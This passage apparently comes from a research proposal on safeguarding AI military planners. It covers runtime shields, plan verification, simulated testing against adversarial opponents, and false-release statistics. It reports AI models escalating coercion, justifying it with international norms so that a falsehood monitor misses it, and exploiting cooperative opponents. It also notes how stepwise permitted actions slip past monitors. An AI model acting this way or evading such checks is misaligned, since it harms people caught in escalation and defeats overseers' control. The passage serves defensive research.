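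This weakness is common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but that they guarantee safety for only one or a few steps. A series of permitted strikes could still provoke B.

Checking the whole plan before execution may help. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a structured plan, formally verifies it before the agent uses any tool, and then enforces the same rules during execution. The agent completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best existing methods, with no policy violations. These were software tasks whose rules programmers could write down, and no enemy was trying to disrupt the plan.

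A can also have the planner look for another way to reach its objective before anyone considers a release. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe a robot that must cross a workspace without entering the same area as an obstacle. Its plan assumes that the obstacle will stay still. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, a monitor detects this, the software drops only the failed assumption, and the robot takes a different route. The rule against entering the obstacle's area still applies. If B destroys a substation, A's planner could similarly reroute power and revise the campaign while A's limit stays in force.

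### Testing the procedure in simulation

A test of the complete procedure needs at least two planners, a shield, simulated sensors and people playing the officials. As in the earlier proposal for testing a single planner, the researchers would script every incident. They would run the simulation against each of the four opponents, and the prober would know everything A publishes. They should also let the prober play many campaigns so it can learn from its failures.

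Different language models could play B, since a procedure that works against only one style of play is not ready for use. Payne describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in game-theory contests, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when that was disastrous.

The researchers should remove one safeguard at a time to find out what each contributes. Removing the warning, for example, will probably weaken protection most against a third party. They should keep the shield running in every test of the planner, because Ray's results show that an agent's behavior without a gate does not predict its behavior with one. They should also vary how much the two detectors' errors overlap.

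Because false releases are rare, measuring their rate takes many harmless incidents. In 1,000 such incidents, a procedure with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000 would produce no false releases 61 percent of the time, but a procedure with four times that rate would also produce none 14 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per 1,000, the researchers would need about 6,000 harmless incidents without a false release. The officials would have to review only the false findings that both detectors supported, about 15 if the detectors were independent and 126 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. The response rate is easier to measure, since the researchers could estimate it to within about five percentage points with 300 deliberate attacks.

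A's tests should score the planner's actions, whatever reasons it gives. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which eight models chose escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time under ordinary instructions and 28.6 percent when the instructions emphasized coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 justified coercive actions by citing international norms. A monitor looking for false statements would have missed this, because the model could justify coercion without lying. In A's tests, a planner could similarly describe each provocative flight over B's power stations as lawful reconnaissance.

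Simulation can reveal failures, but it cannot rule out failures nobody thought to simulate. Fujimoto and Benz state that no method currently exists for verifying whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government could therefore first run the procedure alongside human planners in exercises, with no authority to release anything, and compare its findings with what investigators later establish.
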